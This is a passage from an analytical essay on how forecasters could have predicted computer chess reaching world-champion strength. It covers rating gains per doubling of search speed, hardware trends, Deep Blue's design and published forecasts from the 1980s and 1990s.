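Frequent draws can keep a machine's rating lead small even when it is likely to win a match. A machine that wins 20% of its games and draws the rest scores 60%, which corresponds to a lead of only 70 rating points. Over six games, it has a 74% chance of winning the match and can't lose it. With the same 60% score but no draws, it would win the match 54% of the time and lose it 18% of the time.

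Branwen raised a different objection in a reply to hippke's post. He was suspicious of the descriptions of Belle's improvement flattening, because Thompson had added one ply at a time, expecting a fixed number of points for each, and apparently never tried fitting another kind of curve. Branwen suspected that Belle would have kept improving along a smooth curve, and that practitioners had mistaken a logarithmic or power law for a levelling-off. This mistake could lead people to give up on adding computing power while it still helps.

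The Houdini series supports him on one point, because its progress did not suddenly stop at any depth. If the first doubling is worth 303 points and each later one is worth 12.6% less than the one before, the resulting figures match all 11 measurements to within 16 points. But a logarithmic law can't explain the series, because it would give the straight line of the technology curve, and Houdini fell steadily below that line.

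Even when the gains shrink smoothly, a forecaster can't tell where they will end. In the Komodo thread, a contributor, Ajedrecista, fitted an S-shaped curve to fastgm's results and got a ceiling 863 points above the slowest version, only about 100 above the fastest. Assuming instead that each gain is 14% smaller than the last fits the same eight gains to within about 14 points, but puts the ceiling about 1,085 points above the slowest version. So even with 24,000 games, the limit is uncertain by more than 200 points. Laskos had inferred from the Komodo results that doubling would stop helping at a rating of 3700 to 3800. In 2020, after Stockfish 12 had reached about 3700, he withdrew such general claims in the same thread, writing that the gain from doubling depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

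### What a forecaster could have known in 1985

In 1985 a forecaster had the Belle ratings up to nine plies and Newborn's count of changed moves up to 11 plies, which gave enough reason to expect future doublings to add less than 100 points each. A machine 700 points short of the target would need seven doublings if the flattening was only due to small samples and the gain was still 100 points, about nine if the gain stayed at 80 points, and more if it kept falling. A date based on 100 points per doubling was therefore better treated as an early estimate than as the middle of the range.

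In a 2005 oral history, Thompson recalled that the curve was "asymptotic" but that Belle was still on the steep part, so he couldn't tell where it would level off.

More games at greater depth would have helped, but they would have taken too long. If an eight-ply search took Belle the three minutes of a tournament move, a nine-ply search would have taken about 16 minutes. A thousand 65-move games between the two versions would then have taken well over two years, and the same match between nine and ten plies about 13 years. Fast games at shallow depths were practical, but they measured the curve far below the champion's level.

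The forecaster also couldn't have known how later programs would behave near that level. Komodo gained 112 points from the doubling that took it from about 2770 to 2880, on a scale that Laskos tied to a list of computer ratings. Fruit, ProDeo and Houdini gained roughly 90 to 135 points per doubling at ratings of 2700 to 2800. These figures all come from self-play by programs with much better search methods than Belle's, so they can't show what Belle would have gained. They do suggest that, for the later programs, the gain per doubling shrank only mildly below the champion's level. Houdini, for example, gained 208 points from the doubling that began at 2100. At that rate it would have reached 2779 after 3.3 doublings, but it took four.

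## Calculating a date from ratings and hardware growth

Once a forecaster had settled on the four inputs, one line of arithmetic gave the date:

years to go = (target rating − present rating) / (points per doubling × doublings per year)

According to Hsu and colleagues, Belle passed 2200, the threshold for an American master, in 1983. Suppose a forecaster that year estimated Belle's rating at about 2250 and chose a target of 2800, 550 points higher. If each doubling of speed added 100 points and computers doubled in speed every two years, machines would gain 50 points a year and reach the target in 11 years, in 1994. If a doubling added only 50 points, they would take 22 years, until 2005. If it added 100 points and came every year, they would take five and a half years, until 1988 or 1989.

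The table gives the dates for these and some intermediate values. It also gives dates for a target of 2700, roughly the rating of Anatoly Karpov, the champion in 1983.

| Points per doubling | Target 2800, speed doubles every year | Target 2800, every 18 months | Target 2800, every two years | Target 2700, speed doubles every year | Target 2700, every 18 months | Target 2700, every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
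| 100 | 1988–89 | 1991 | 1994 | 1987–88 | 1990 | 1992 |
| 80 | 1990 | 1993 | 1997 | 1989 | 1991 | 1994 |
| 50 | 1994 | 1999–2000 | 2005 | 1992 | 1996–97 | 2001 |

Belle's results beyond six plies implied a gain of about 80 rating points per doubling of speed. A value of 50 allows for the gain to shrink further. *The New Chess World Champion* gives 50 as the usual estimate for about 2004, when programs were much stronger, and a figure closer to 30 for 2014.

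The dates run from 1987 to 2005, and a forecaster in 1983 could have defended most of them. The entry for 80 points and a doubling every two years turned out to be right, but nothing known at the time distinguished it from the entries around it.

The formula multiplies points per doubling by doublings per year, so halving either one doubles the wait. The wait also roughly doubles if both are 30% lower than the forecaster assumed. The target rating matters less. Lowering it by 100 points shortens every wait by 18%, or about two years of an 11-year wait and four years of a 22-year wait.

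In practice, the forecast depends most on the least certain input, the speed of the best chess machine. That speed was hard to predict because it stayed flat for years and then rose several-fold within two years. The number of rating points gained per doubling of speed was better known, since Thompson's first experiment had narrowed it to roughly 65 to 135.

### Solving for speed instead of a date

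The builders of Deep Blue used the same reasoning to work out how fast their machine had to be. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) started from Kasparov's easy win over Deep Thought in October 1989. They put the rating difference at roughly 350 points and added another 200 because Kasparov had studied the machine's games. Deep Thought had to make up 550 points, which happens to be the gap in the example above.

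At about 200 points per ply, they estimated that Deep Thought needed to search three more plies to match Kasparov. Each extra ply requires six times the speed, so three require 6³, or 216, times the speed. Deep Thought examined 700,000 positions per second, so it would have to examine about 150 million per second, the speed they gave for an even match. *Deep Blue chip talk* (Fotland, 1998) reports that Hsu described the same three-ply gap in a lecture after the match, saying that Deep Thought's search was equivalent to 10 plies and that beating Kasparov took 13.

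The required speed is much more sensitive to the inputs than the date is, because a modest difference in rating corresponds to a large multiple of speed. At 200 points per ply, a gain of 550 points takes exactly 2.75 plies, which requires 97 million positions per second. The 1995 paper describes the gain as close to 100 points per doubling of speed, but 200 points per ply, with each ply taking six times the work, is 77 points per doubling. At a full 100 points per doubling, 32 million positions per second would have been enough. If speed doubles every two years, going from 32 million to 150 million takes four and a half years.

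At that rate, ordinary hardware progress would have produced the 216-fold increase in speed around 2005. The team designed a machine to reach that speed sooner.

### Choosing a measure of computing power

For a given program, positions per second is the measure most closely tied to search depth, but it is less reliable for comparing different programs. A program can examine more positions by evaluating each one less carefully, and will then play worse at the same depth. Special hardware changes this trade-off. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) point out in *Deep Blue* that their machine's evaluation took a fixed time, whereas a software program slows down as programmers add features to its evaluation. A million positions per second could therefore produce stronger play on Deep Blue than on an ordinary computer.

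Hsu and colleagues reported in 1995 that Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree Hitech, played well above the level that Belle's curve implied for their speeds. They were not sure why, but suggested that Belle's design was not suited to higher speeds, that the later machines gained from following selected lines more deeply, or that deep searches need different chess knowledge.

Positions per second also had no history outside chess, so a forecaster could not look up how fast it was likely to grow. General-purpose computers, by contrast, had a long record of growth in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). MIPS also allowed comparisons beyond chess. For example, Moravec (1998) estimated in *ROBOT* that chess machines reached world-champion strength when their specialised processing power was about 3% of a human brain's.

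Deep Blue's chess chips did not run ordinary instructions, so their speed in MIPS is an estimate of how many instructions per second a general-purpose computer would need to do the same work. In 1995, Hsu and his co-authors assumed 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position and put one chip at 10,000 MIPS. Hsu (1999) put the figures at up to 40,000 instructions per position and 100,000 MIPS, although the chip examined fewer positions per second than predicted in 1995. The later figures were for a revised chip with a more elaborate evaluation function, which may explain part of the increase. A tenfold difference in MIPS is 3.3 doublings, or more than six years of progress at one doubling every two years.

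The forecaster can also relate ratings to the calendar year instead of computing power. The yearly gain in rating then includes the effects of faster processors, larger budgets and better programs.

### Why record speeds did not follow the processor trend

The table shows the speeds of the leading machines. The figure for Belle comes from the Computer History Museum, the figures for Cray Blitz and Hitech come from the 1990 article by Hsu and colleagues, and the rest come from Campbell and colleagues.

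| Machine | Year | Chess processors | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1980 | – | 160,000 |
| Cray Blitz | 1986 | – | 100,000 |
| Hitech | 1986 | – | 120,000 |
| ChipTest, improved version | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000 to 2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million |

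Published speeds for the same machine differ. Descriptions of Deep Thought usually refer to the two-processor version, which searched 700,000 or 750,000 positions per second. Its predecessor, ChipTest, searched up to 500,000. The usual figure for the 1997 Deep Blue, 200 million, was its speed in quiet positions. It averaged about 100 million in complicated positions, and 126 million over the whole match in searches longer than a minute. Using 200 million instead of 126 million adds two-thirds of a doubling to the machine's speed.

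A forecaster in 1986 who looked only at these record speeds would have found no growth in six years, so the formula would have given no date. Two years later, Deep Thought was nearly six times as fast as Hitech. Speed had doubled every nine or ten months, and a forecaster who projected that rate forward would have expected a champion very soon.

Custom hardware caused much of this unevenness. A general-purpose computer needs many instructions to generate and evaluate a chess move, while a chess chip has circuits that do only this. The speed gain can be enormous, but it comes all at once, when someone finishes a design. According to the Computer History Museum, Belle, a $17,000 chess machine, beat Cray Blitz running on a $10 million supercomputer in 1982.

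ChipTest, and later Deep Thought, grew out of a chip that Hsu began designing as a graduate student in June 1985. According to the 1990 article by Hsu and colleagues, the chip could process up to two million moves per second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips together. Hsu spent six months on the design and used a rather coarse manufacturing process. The jump in speed therefore came more from his design than from the latest chip technology, and no one could have predicted its date from a curve of processor speeds.

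Hsu also set his goal without extrapolating processor speeds. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), he recalled seeing Belle as a student and wondering what would happen if it were 1,000 times faster. He later described this speedup as one of his original goals for Deep Thought. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which take 20 years at one every two years. It would bring Belle to 160 million positions per second, within the range of the 1997 Deep Blue. At 200 points per ply and a branching factor of six, it would add about 770 points and raise a machine rated 2250 to just over 3000, if the gain per ply did not shrink.

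Running many chips at once gave Deep Blue most of its speed, but each added chip contributed less. Alpha-beta pruning uses the results for earlier moves to skip work on later ones. Processors that examine several moves at the same time don't yet have those results, so they either wait or do work that a single processor would have skipped. Deep Blue also had one computer that handed out work to all the others, and Campbell and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck.

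The machine was less efficient than its designers had expected. In 1995 they planned for 1,024 chips working at 30% efficiency, which would have given about a billion positions per second. Campbell and colleagues later estimated, from indirect evidence, that the finished machine's efficiency was about 8% in complicated positions and 12% in quiet ones. Its 480 chips were therefore only as fast as roughly 40 to 60 fully efficient ones. A smaller version with 24 chips examined 20 to 30 million positions per second, so 20 times as many chips made the machine only five to seven times as fast. A forecast based on the number of chips would have predicted 4.3 doublings in speed, but the actual gain was about two and a half. The team could have improved the efficiency, but chose to work on the evaluation function between the two Kasparov matches.

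Money could also move a machine years ahead of the trend. The parts for ChipTest cost no more than $500 to $1,000, and Deep Thought began with about $5,000 from Hsu's adviser. For Deep Blue, IBM paid for several years of chip design and a supercomputer to control the chips. The supercomputer had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, but Hsu noted that at least one computer of the same type had over 4,000 processors. He calculated that anyone willing to spend the money could build a machine more than 100 times as fast as Deep Blue without a faster chip. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, which would ordinarily take 13 years.

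To forecast a record machine, a forecaster has to project both how much speed a given sum will buy and how much a sponsor will spend. The processor trend helps only with the first. In 1983, nobody could have calculated that a computer company would take on a student project six years later.

### Fitting the rating directly to the year

A shortcut is to plot the best machine's rating against the year and extend the line to the target rating. The number of years left is then the rating gap divided by the yearly gain, so the forecaster doesn't need the points gained per doubling of hardware speed or the trend in hardware speed.

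A forecaster in 1983 could have done this with two machines. Richard Greenblatt's program started at about 1400, the bottom of the American class C, in 1966, and Belle reached 2200 in 1983. That is 800 points in 17 years, or 47 a year, close to the 45 that Kurzweil later used. At this rate, the remaining 600 points to 2800 would take nearly 13 years, which gives a date of 1996. Measuring the rate from 1979, when the leading program passed 2000, gives 50 points a year and a date of 1995.

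Agreement this good is partly luck, and a short stretch of data can badly mislead. For example, Deep Thought achieved a rating of just over 2650 in 25 consecutive games in 1988. A line from Belle's rating in 1983 through that result rises 90 points a year and reaches 2800 around 1990.

Such a line doesn't show why ratings rise. If processor speeds stopped growing, or the main sponsor withdrew, it would still give the same date until several years of slower gains had flattened it. An engineer also couldn't use it to estimate how strong a machine 1,000 times as fast would be.

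The shortcut can nevertheless be safer, because it includes improvements that a calculation from speed leaves out. Berliner (1990) wrote that Hitech's American rating had risen from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 without any increase in hardware speed. The formula would have predicted no improvement over that period. Hitech gained 263 points in five years, or about 53 a year, which is slightly more than the 50 the formula gives when hardware speed doubles every two years and each doubling adds 100 points. Hitech was a new program in 1985 and presumably had mistakes that were easy to correct, so other programs may have gained less.

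Using the year also avoids estimating two uncertain rates and multiplying them. If points per doubling fall while teams find better search methods, the better methods can partly offset the fall, and the rating may keep rising steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found fairly regular progress over the history of computer chess, except for a notable jump in 2008, equal to about four years of progress.

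The forecaster still has to decide which machines to plot. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which covers programs on home computers. The top program on that list first passed the highest human rating in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's victory, with Rybka 1.2 at 2902 and Kasparov at 2851. A line through home computers therefore estimates when a home computer will pass the best human, which may be years after the fastest machine does.

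### Errors in the ratings

Mixing national and international ratings can change the gap by 100 points or more. Deep Thought had an American rating of 2552 in 1990, and Kasparov's best international rating at the time was about 2800. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of about 250 points, but the machine's builders put it at roughly 350 in 1989. In a 1990 article, Hsu and colleagues described a rating of 3400 as 500 points above Kasparov's record, which implies that they placed him near 2900 on the American scale. At a gain of 50 points a year, the missing 100 points would make the forecast two years too early.

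In *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, Alliot (1990) translated a commentary in which Pierre Nolot compared the machine's projected rating of 3400 with Kasparov's 2800. Nolot pointed out that such a machine should win 23 or 24 games out of 25, and asked why its designers spoke only of a serious challenge. Hsu replied that the figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it. Nolot's check works for any forecast of this kind. If the projected rating implies an absurdly one-sided match, the forecaster has probably extrapolated too far.

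The starting rating is also uncertain, because machines played so few games against people. Deep Thought's official rating of 2552 included games from before it reached full speed. Its results after August 1988 alone gave a rating above 2600, and its best 25 games gave one above 2650. At 50 points a year, starting from the highest of these figures instead of the lowest would make the forecast date two years earlier. There was even less evidence for Deep Blue. Hsu calculated a rating of about 2875 from the 1997 match, but warned against taking it too seriously because it came from six games.

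The champion's rating can also rise while the machine is catching up. It rose by about eight points a year between 1983, when Karpov held the title at about 2700, and 1997, when Kasparov held it at around 2815. To allow for this, the forecaster starts from the champion's present rating and subtracts the champion's yearly gain from the machine's. A machine that started 450 points behind in 1983 and gained 50 points a year would then close the gap at 42 points a year and draw level in late 1993 instead of 1992. If the machine gained only 25 points a year, it would close the gap at 17 points a year and draw level in 2009 instead of 2001.

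## The forecasts made with this method

Several people published forecasts of this kind before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. Others described their forecasts, or drew their curves, only afterwards. These later accounts are weaker evidence for the method, because the forecasters already knew the result and may have better remembered the figures that fitted it.

David Levy, a well-known sceptic, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won. By 1986, even he was treating the champion's defeat as a question of timing in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, published in a journal for specialists in computer games (Levy, 1986). In the title, Levy assumes that the winner would be a brute-force program, as any forecast from hardware speed must.

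### A rating of 3400 in 1992

In October 1990, Hsu and colleagues published a forecast that the machine that became Deep Blue would examine about a billion positions per second, compared with Deep Thought's 750,000. They expected a new chip to search at least three million positions per second, more than three times as many as all of Deep Thought. Combining 1,000 of these chips would multiply the speed by at least another 300.

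The team expected this machine to search 14 or 15 plies in most positions and 30 to 60 in forcing lines. At a branching factor of six, a thousandfold increase in speed adds nearly four plies to the search. At 200 points per ply, four plies add 800 points, or 80 points per doubling of speed. That raises a machine from 2600, about Deep Thought's level at full speed, to 3400.

The commentator Pierre Nolot objected that a machine rated 3400 would beat Kasparov easily, yet the team expected speed alone to produce only a serious challenge. If a serious challenge means an even match, the team expected a rating of about 2900, or 30 points per doubling of speed. Hsu later expressed reservations about the 3400 figure, so the lower forecast is probably closer to what the team believed.

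The year 1992 came from the construction schedule. The team expected the machine to play its first game that year, so the forecast of a victory "perhaps as soon as 1992" allowed almost no time for delays or correcting faults.

The team already had one reason for caution from two games against Kasparov in October 1989, when it used an experimental six-processor version of Deep Thought. This version could examine more than two million positions per second, and at 80 points per doubling the extra speed should have been worth about 110 points. Kasparov won both games easily, and the team found the machine's play disappointing. The experimental software turned out to have faults, so the team went back to two processors for a game against Anatoly Karpov in February 1990. The Kasparov games show that a faster machine may not play better until it works properly, though two games are too few to show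 that speed had stopped helping.

Kasparov disputed the forecast. He told the team that a machine searching a billion positions per second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He argued that the very best players could prepare to exploit a machine's special weaknesses. If so, a machine's rating against other opponents would overstate its chances against him. The builders came to accept part of this argument, and their 1995 calculation added 200 points to the gap because Kasparov had studied Deep Thought's games.

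Nolot also doubted that the line would continue up to the level of the best players. He wrote that strategy matters more among strong players, and that Deep Thought had none and would probably still have none in 1992. Alliot, who translated his commentary, disagreed. He thought a champion could beat such a machine only by playing well strategically and avoiding every tactical mistake, and that few games, even in world championships, were free of such mistakes. He expected a machine to beat the champion within a few years by tactics alone. Neither man had measurements from play at that level.

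Other people were just as optimistic without showing a calculation. COMPUTE! (1990) reported in its February issue that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, predicted a computer world champion within four years. *ComputerChess History*, written after Kasparov's 1989 win, gives an estimate of "a few years". These predictions can't count for or against the method because they give no inputs.

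### Berliner's objection

Hans Berliner's team reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year, based on the self-play matches of Hitech and its simplified version, Lotech. Regan quotes their abstract, which states that projections had "time and again" overestimated the actual gain and concludes that deeper search without more chess knowledge would "not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". Murray Campbell co-wrote both this paper and the forecast of 3400.

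Berliner's team gave no date but said that programs would first have to know more about chess. Hsu's team also planned to add knowledge. They admitted that Deep Thought's evaluation function still seemed worse than those of the top commercial chess machines, and they hoped to close the gap soon. The teams disagreed about how much speed alone would help. Hsu's team assumed that each ply beyond the tenth or so would add 200 points, while Berliner's team thought that such plies would add too little to make up for missing knowledge.

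The matches provide little support for such a strong conclusion. Hitech's extra knowledge was worth only about one ply of search, which a program would gain in about five years if hardware doubled in speed every two years. For Berliner's conclusion to hold, the gap in knowledge between a program and a world champion would have to be worth much more than one ply, or the gain from searching deeper would have to become much smaller. The matches could not establish either, because they were between two related programs searching only four to nine plies.

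His warning about past projections is harder to dismiss, because if earlier forecasters had regularly expected too much from faster hardware, that was a reason to discount the next forecast, regardless of the self-play data. Regan places Deep Blue between the two projections.

### A machine 7,500 times as fast as Deep Thought

Robinson (1995) made a similar calculation, with a much smaller gain per doubling, in *Speculation*, a section of the book *Parallel Computing Works!*. The calculation estimated how strong a chess machine could become within five years using the techniques of the time. Robinson's version dates from March 1995, but the calculation starts from Deep Thought as the best machine of 1990, so the five years end in 1995.

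Robinson credited Deep Thought with about 500,000 positions per second. If speed doubled every year for five years, better designs and manufacturing would make each processor about 30 times as fast. Using about 1,000 of these processors together would make the machine another 250 times as fast, an estimate based on the book's experiments with a chess program on a parallel computer. The combined speedup of 7,500 gives 3.75 billion positions per second.

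A factor of 7,500 is 12.9 doublings. Robinson assumed that each doubling above a rating of 2500 adds 40 points, so the total gain is 515 points. Added to a starting rating of about 2500, this gives Robinson's forecast of a rating near 3000.

Robinson called the figure of 40 "a naive extrapolation" of Thompson's results. Thompson's matches stopped at nine plies, where Belle was still gaining about 80 points per doubling, so Robinson was assuming that the gain would halve at higher ratings. Nobody had measured such a drop, but the assumption did allow for some flattening, whereas Hsu's team had extrapolated in a straight line.

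The hardware estimate was less careful. A 250-fold speedup from 1,000 processors means an efficiency of 25%, but Deep Blue later reached only about 10%. The error would have made little difference to the rating, though, because a drop from 25% to 10% is a loss of 1.3 doublings in speed, or about 53 points at 40 points per doubling.

Robinson cautioned that a machine rated 3000 might still lose to the champion. Its style would be extremely unbalanced, and the best human players might defeat it through very deep positional play. Nobody knew how well the search would work if communication between processors failed to keep up with their speed. Robinson also noted that top computer scientists had lost a series of bets to Levy through overconfidence.

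### Gains that shrink with every doubling

The chess programmer John Stanback let the gain fall continuously in his forecast, which he posted in the newsgroup thread that Uski started. The identifier of Uski's message contains a time code for 6 September 1996, which would place the discussion about eight months before Kasparov's defeat.

Stanback supposed that a top program for personal computers would have a rating of 2200 at 1,000 positions per second and 2270 at 2,000. He then made each further doubling worth about 10% less than the one before. His full table has 17 speeds, five of which show how the gain shrinks:

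| Positions per second | Rating | Gain from the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2200 | 70 |
| 16,000 | 2441 | 46 |
| 256,000 | 2598 | 30 |
| 4 million | 2701 | 20 |
| 64 million | 2763 | – |

The last step in the full table adds only 8 points, although the 10% rule would give about 14. Without this apparent error, the table would end near 2770.

Stanback credited Deep Blue with 250 million positions per second but treated these as equivalent to 64 million on an ordinary computer, because parallel processing and special hardware probably made its search less efficient. This gave Deep Blue a rating of 2763, and he remarked that it "could be tough to beat Kasparov". Kasparov was rated about 2815 in 1997, so Stanback's estimate made him a narrow favourite, with Deep Blue expected to score 43%, or 2.6 points out of six.

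His rule also has a ceiling, which he didn't mention. All the doublings together add at most 700 points (70/0.1), so the rating can never pass 2900. Near the ceiling, a small change in the target rating greatly changes the speed required. A program would reach 2800 at about 360 million positions per second, but it would need about a billion to reach 2815.

Stanback thought that a personal computer's more accurate evaluation might reduce Deep Blue's lead over a good PC program from 235 points to about 100. Robert Hyatt replied in the thread that the lead was certainly more than 100 and more likely about 300, noting that Deep Thought had won a prize for playing at grandmaster level over 24 consecutive games, which no PC program had come close to doing. He also relayed a report from Hsu that Hsu's machine had scored over 90% against Fritz. A 90% score corresponds to a difference of about 380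 points, considerably more than Stanback's table implied, but the result was between computers and came second-hand from the machine's builder.

Louis Geoffroy proposed a different curve, in which a program's rating rises with the square root of its search depth, so the gain from the thirteenth ply is 40% smaller than the gain from the fifth. Under Stanback's rule, it is 87% smaller if each ply takes 2.46 doublings. Geoffroy's curve also flattens, but it has no ceiling, so the rating of a fast enough machine would pass any champion's. The self-play data of the time were too noisy to show which curve was closer to the truth.

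To compare the three numerical forecasts, suppose a machine is rated 2600 in 1990 and needs to reach 2800. For Stanback, the table uses his gain of 30 points per doubling at about 2600, falling by 10% with each further doubling.

| Forecast | Gain per doubling | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every year | Date if speed doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 80 | 2.5 | 1992–93 | 1995 |
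| Robinson | 40 | 5 | 1995 | 2000 |
| Stanback | 30, then falling | 10.4 | 2000 | 2010–11 |

None of the forecasters published these dates. Hsu's team and Robinson had in mind special machines far ahead of the ordinary trend, and Stanback was estimating the strength of a machine that already existed. The table shows only how much their assumptions about the gain differed. With a target of 2900, close to Kasparov's level on the American scale, the gap widens further. Hsu's figure requires 3.8 doublings and Robinson's 7.5, while Stanback's machine never quite reaches the target.

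### Kurzweil's deadline and his later account

Kurzweil (1990) wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines* between 1986 and 1989. In a short section called "The World Chess Championship", he predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. A deadline is easier to meet than a forecast of a specific year, since this one would have been right if the champion had lost in 1991, 1995 or 1999.

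Kurzweil later gave a more exact account. He recalled that computers had been gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human rating stayed essentially fixed, so computers were due to pass the best human in 1998. He used the shortcut of plotting rating against calendar year.

The two statements are compatible, since 1998 falls before 2000. But Kurzweil already knew that Deep Blue had won in 1997 when he gave this account. For judging the method, it is safer to take the deadline in the book as his prediction and the 1998 crossing as his explanation of it.

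He may have started from the rating of Hitech, which Regan describes as the first machine recognised as passing 2400, in 1988. A line that gains 45 points a year and reaches 2800 in 1998 passes through about 2395 in 1989, which is close to Hitech's rating and well below Deep Thought's. Starting from Deep Thought's official 2552 in 1990, the same rate would have reached 2800 by about the end of 1995, so choosing Hitech would have made the forecast more than two years later. The choice of Hitech is an inference from his numbers, and other combinations of a starting rating and a target would give the same year.

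Kurzweil made another forecast in October 2002, the month when the commercial program Deep Fritz drew an eight-game match 4–4 with the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik. He predicted that chess programs on ordinary personal computers would routinely defeat all humans within the decade. He made this forecast in advance, but it was about a different event, because the machine now had to be cheap and its wins routine. The forecaster therefore needed to extrapolate the speed of personal computers instead of the speed of the fastest machines.

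### Thompson's 12 or 13 plies

Ken Thompson's estimate has a similar timing problem, because he described it in his 2005 oral history but dated it to the early 1980s, when he was running his experiments with Belle. He had worked out, in a calculation he called "really fake-y", that a machine searching around 12 or 13 plies would be world class. He said it would compete for the title, though it might not win.

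Thompson did not explain how he reached his estimate of 12 or 13 plies, but his other figures allow a rough check. He recalled that Belle easily searched eight full plies and was probably rated about 2300, about 500 points short of 2800. At 217 points per ply, the average in his larger experiment, Belle would have needed only 2.3 more plies, reaching 2800 between 10 and 11 plies. His estimate implies that each further ply adds only 100 to 125 points. He may have allowed for the flattening he had seen, or added a margin. Either way, his estimate was more cautious than the straight line that people associate with his experiments.

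Thompson gave a search depth instead of a year, so a forecaster has to convert the depth into a speed and the speed into a date. Searching four or five plies deeper than Belle at a branching factor of 5.5 takes 900 to 5,000 times Belle's speed, or roughly 150 to 800 million positions per second. If speed had doubled every two years from 1983, machines would have reached this range between 2003 and 2008. Thompson's depth therefore gives an earlier date only if someone builds a machine well ahead of the ordinary hardware trend.

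By 2005 he could have known that Deep Blue generally searched about 12 plies. His memory of the early 1980s may be accurate, but a forecaster's recollection of a number that proved about right deserves less weight than a published number.

### Moravec's chart

The chart people most often associate with forecasting chess from computing power is Hans Moravec's, which he drew after the match. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of his book *ROBOT*, plots the ratings of chess machines against their processing power. The ratings rise from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997.

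Moravec had been writing about computing power and intelligence for two decades, but he seems to have made no dated forecast for chess before the match. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he argued that researchers' computers were about a million times too slow to match a human brain. He thought that cheaper electronics could close this gap in about ten years. He projected that the cost of computing would fall by a factor of 100 in the first five years and by another factor of ten in the next five, after which a million-dollar machine would be powerful enough. The essay does not give a date for a chess champion.

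In a 1978 revision of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) noted that a program from Northwestern University had won the Minnesota Open in March 1977, running on a computer about 20 times as fast as those that chess programs had used before. Gillogly and Newborn drew their curves from this kind of observation a year later, but Moravec did not extrapolate from it. He did suppose that machines able to think as well as humans might begin to appear in ten years, which would presumably have included a chess champion by about 1988. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he looked 40 years ahead to a personal computer with as much computing power as a human brain, which is not a chess forecast either.

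Moravec's description of the 1998 chart is enough to estimate its slope. He attributes the progress especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore, which is about 23 doublings. Ratings rose by some 1,900 points, or about 82 points per doubling on average, almost the same as the figure behind Hsu's 3400.

The resemblance does not confirm that speed alone was worth 80 points. Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas, collections of known openings and endings, and better scoring of positions, so the slope, as in Newborn's plot, reflects both better programs and faster hardware.

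The early ratings are also rough. According to Hsu and colleagues, programmers could not get a machine to follow all the rules of chess until 1958, two years after the chart begins. No program played as well as an average tournament player until eight years later. A rating of 800 for 1956 can only be someone's judgment of how well a primitive program played. Moravec's caption gives no source for the individual ratings, and Regan calls them "ascribed".

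Regan found that the points at the upper end of the chart closely follow a straight line up to Deep Thought II, at 11 plies and a rating near 2700. Extending that line would seem to justify the projection of 3400. Deep Blue, however, lies well below it, at 13 plies and a rating of only 2700 to 2750. At 200 points per ply, the two extra plies should have raised its rating to about 3100, so it fell about 350 to 400 points short.

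Part of this shortfall may arise because the rating Moravec used was too low. A machine that had just beaten Kasparov could hardly be much weaker than he was. Hsu calculated a rating of about 2875 from the six games, but even that is more than 200 points below the line. Anyone who had drawn the line through the points up to Deep Thought II and extended it to Deep Blue's depth would have expected a much more one-sided match.

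### From Deep Blue to the brain

Moravec used the chess result to support his estimate of the computing power of the human brain. He reached that estimate by a separate route. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion before sending signals to the brain. It processes about ten images per second, each with about a million points. A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina's work therefore takes:

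100 instructions × 1 million points × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its power at 100 million MIPS. He put Deep Blue's chess chips at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, or about one-thirtieth of a brain. Moravec argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and that the result therefore supported the estimate from the retina.

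The argument is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec derived it from the comparison itself and then judged it plausible. If Deep Blue had won with 30,000 MIPS, the required efficiency would have been one in 3,000, which would also have seemed plausible because the brain did not evolve to play chess. The outcome would have counted against his estimate only if a machine had needed more power than the whole brain to win. Even then, he could have replied that brute force is an inefficient way to play.

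The problem is clearer with his 1976 estimate, which put the brain at about a million times the power of the PDP-10, a common research computer. He assumed that the PDP-10 executed an instruction in a millionth of a second, or 1 MIPS, so the brain came to about a million MIPS, one-hundredth of his later figure. By the 1976 estimate, Deep Blue had three times the brain's power.

The figure for Deep Blue is uncertain too. At 200 million positions per second, a rating of 3 million MIPS assumes 15,000 instructions per position. The builders' estimates ranged from 2,000 to 40,000, which would have given Deep Blue between 0.4% and 8% of the power Moravec estimated for the human brain, and nothing in that range would have conflicted with his argument.

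Moravec had better support for his point that chess hardware advanced so steadily because the game's prestige attracted large computer companies and designers of special machines. According to his chapter, chess was the major visible exception in a field where the power available to most programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers became cheaper, but research budgets shrank and more people shared them. Researchers had access to $10 million machines in the mid-1960s but were using $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. A forecaster could therefore assume that the best chess programs would get much faster hardware over the years, though the same assumption would have failed for most of artificial intelligence during those three decades.

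## Scoring the forecasts against the outcome and against expert judgment

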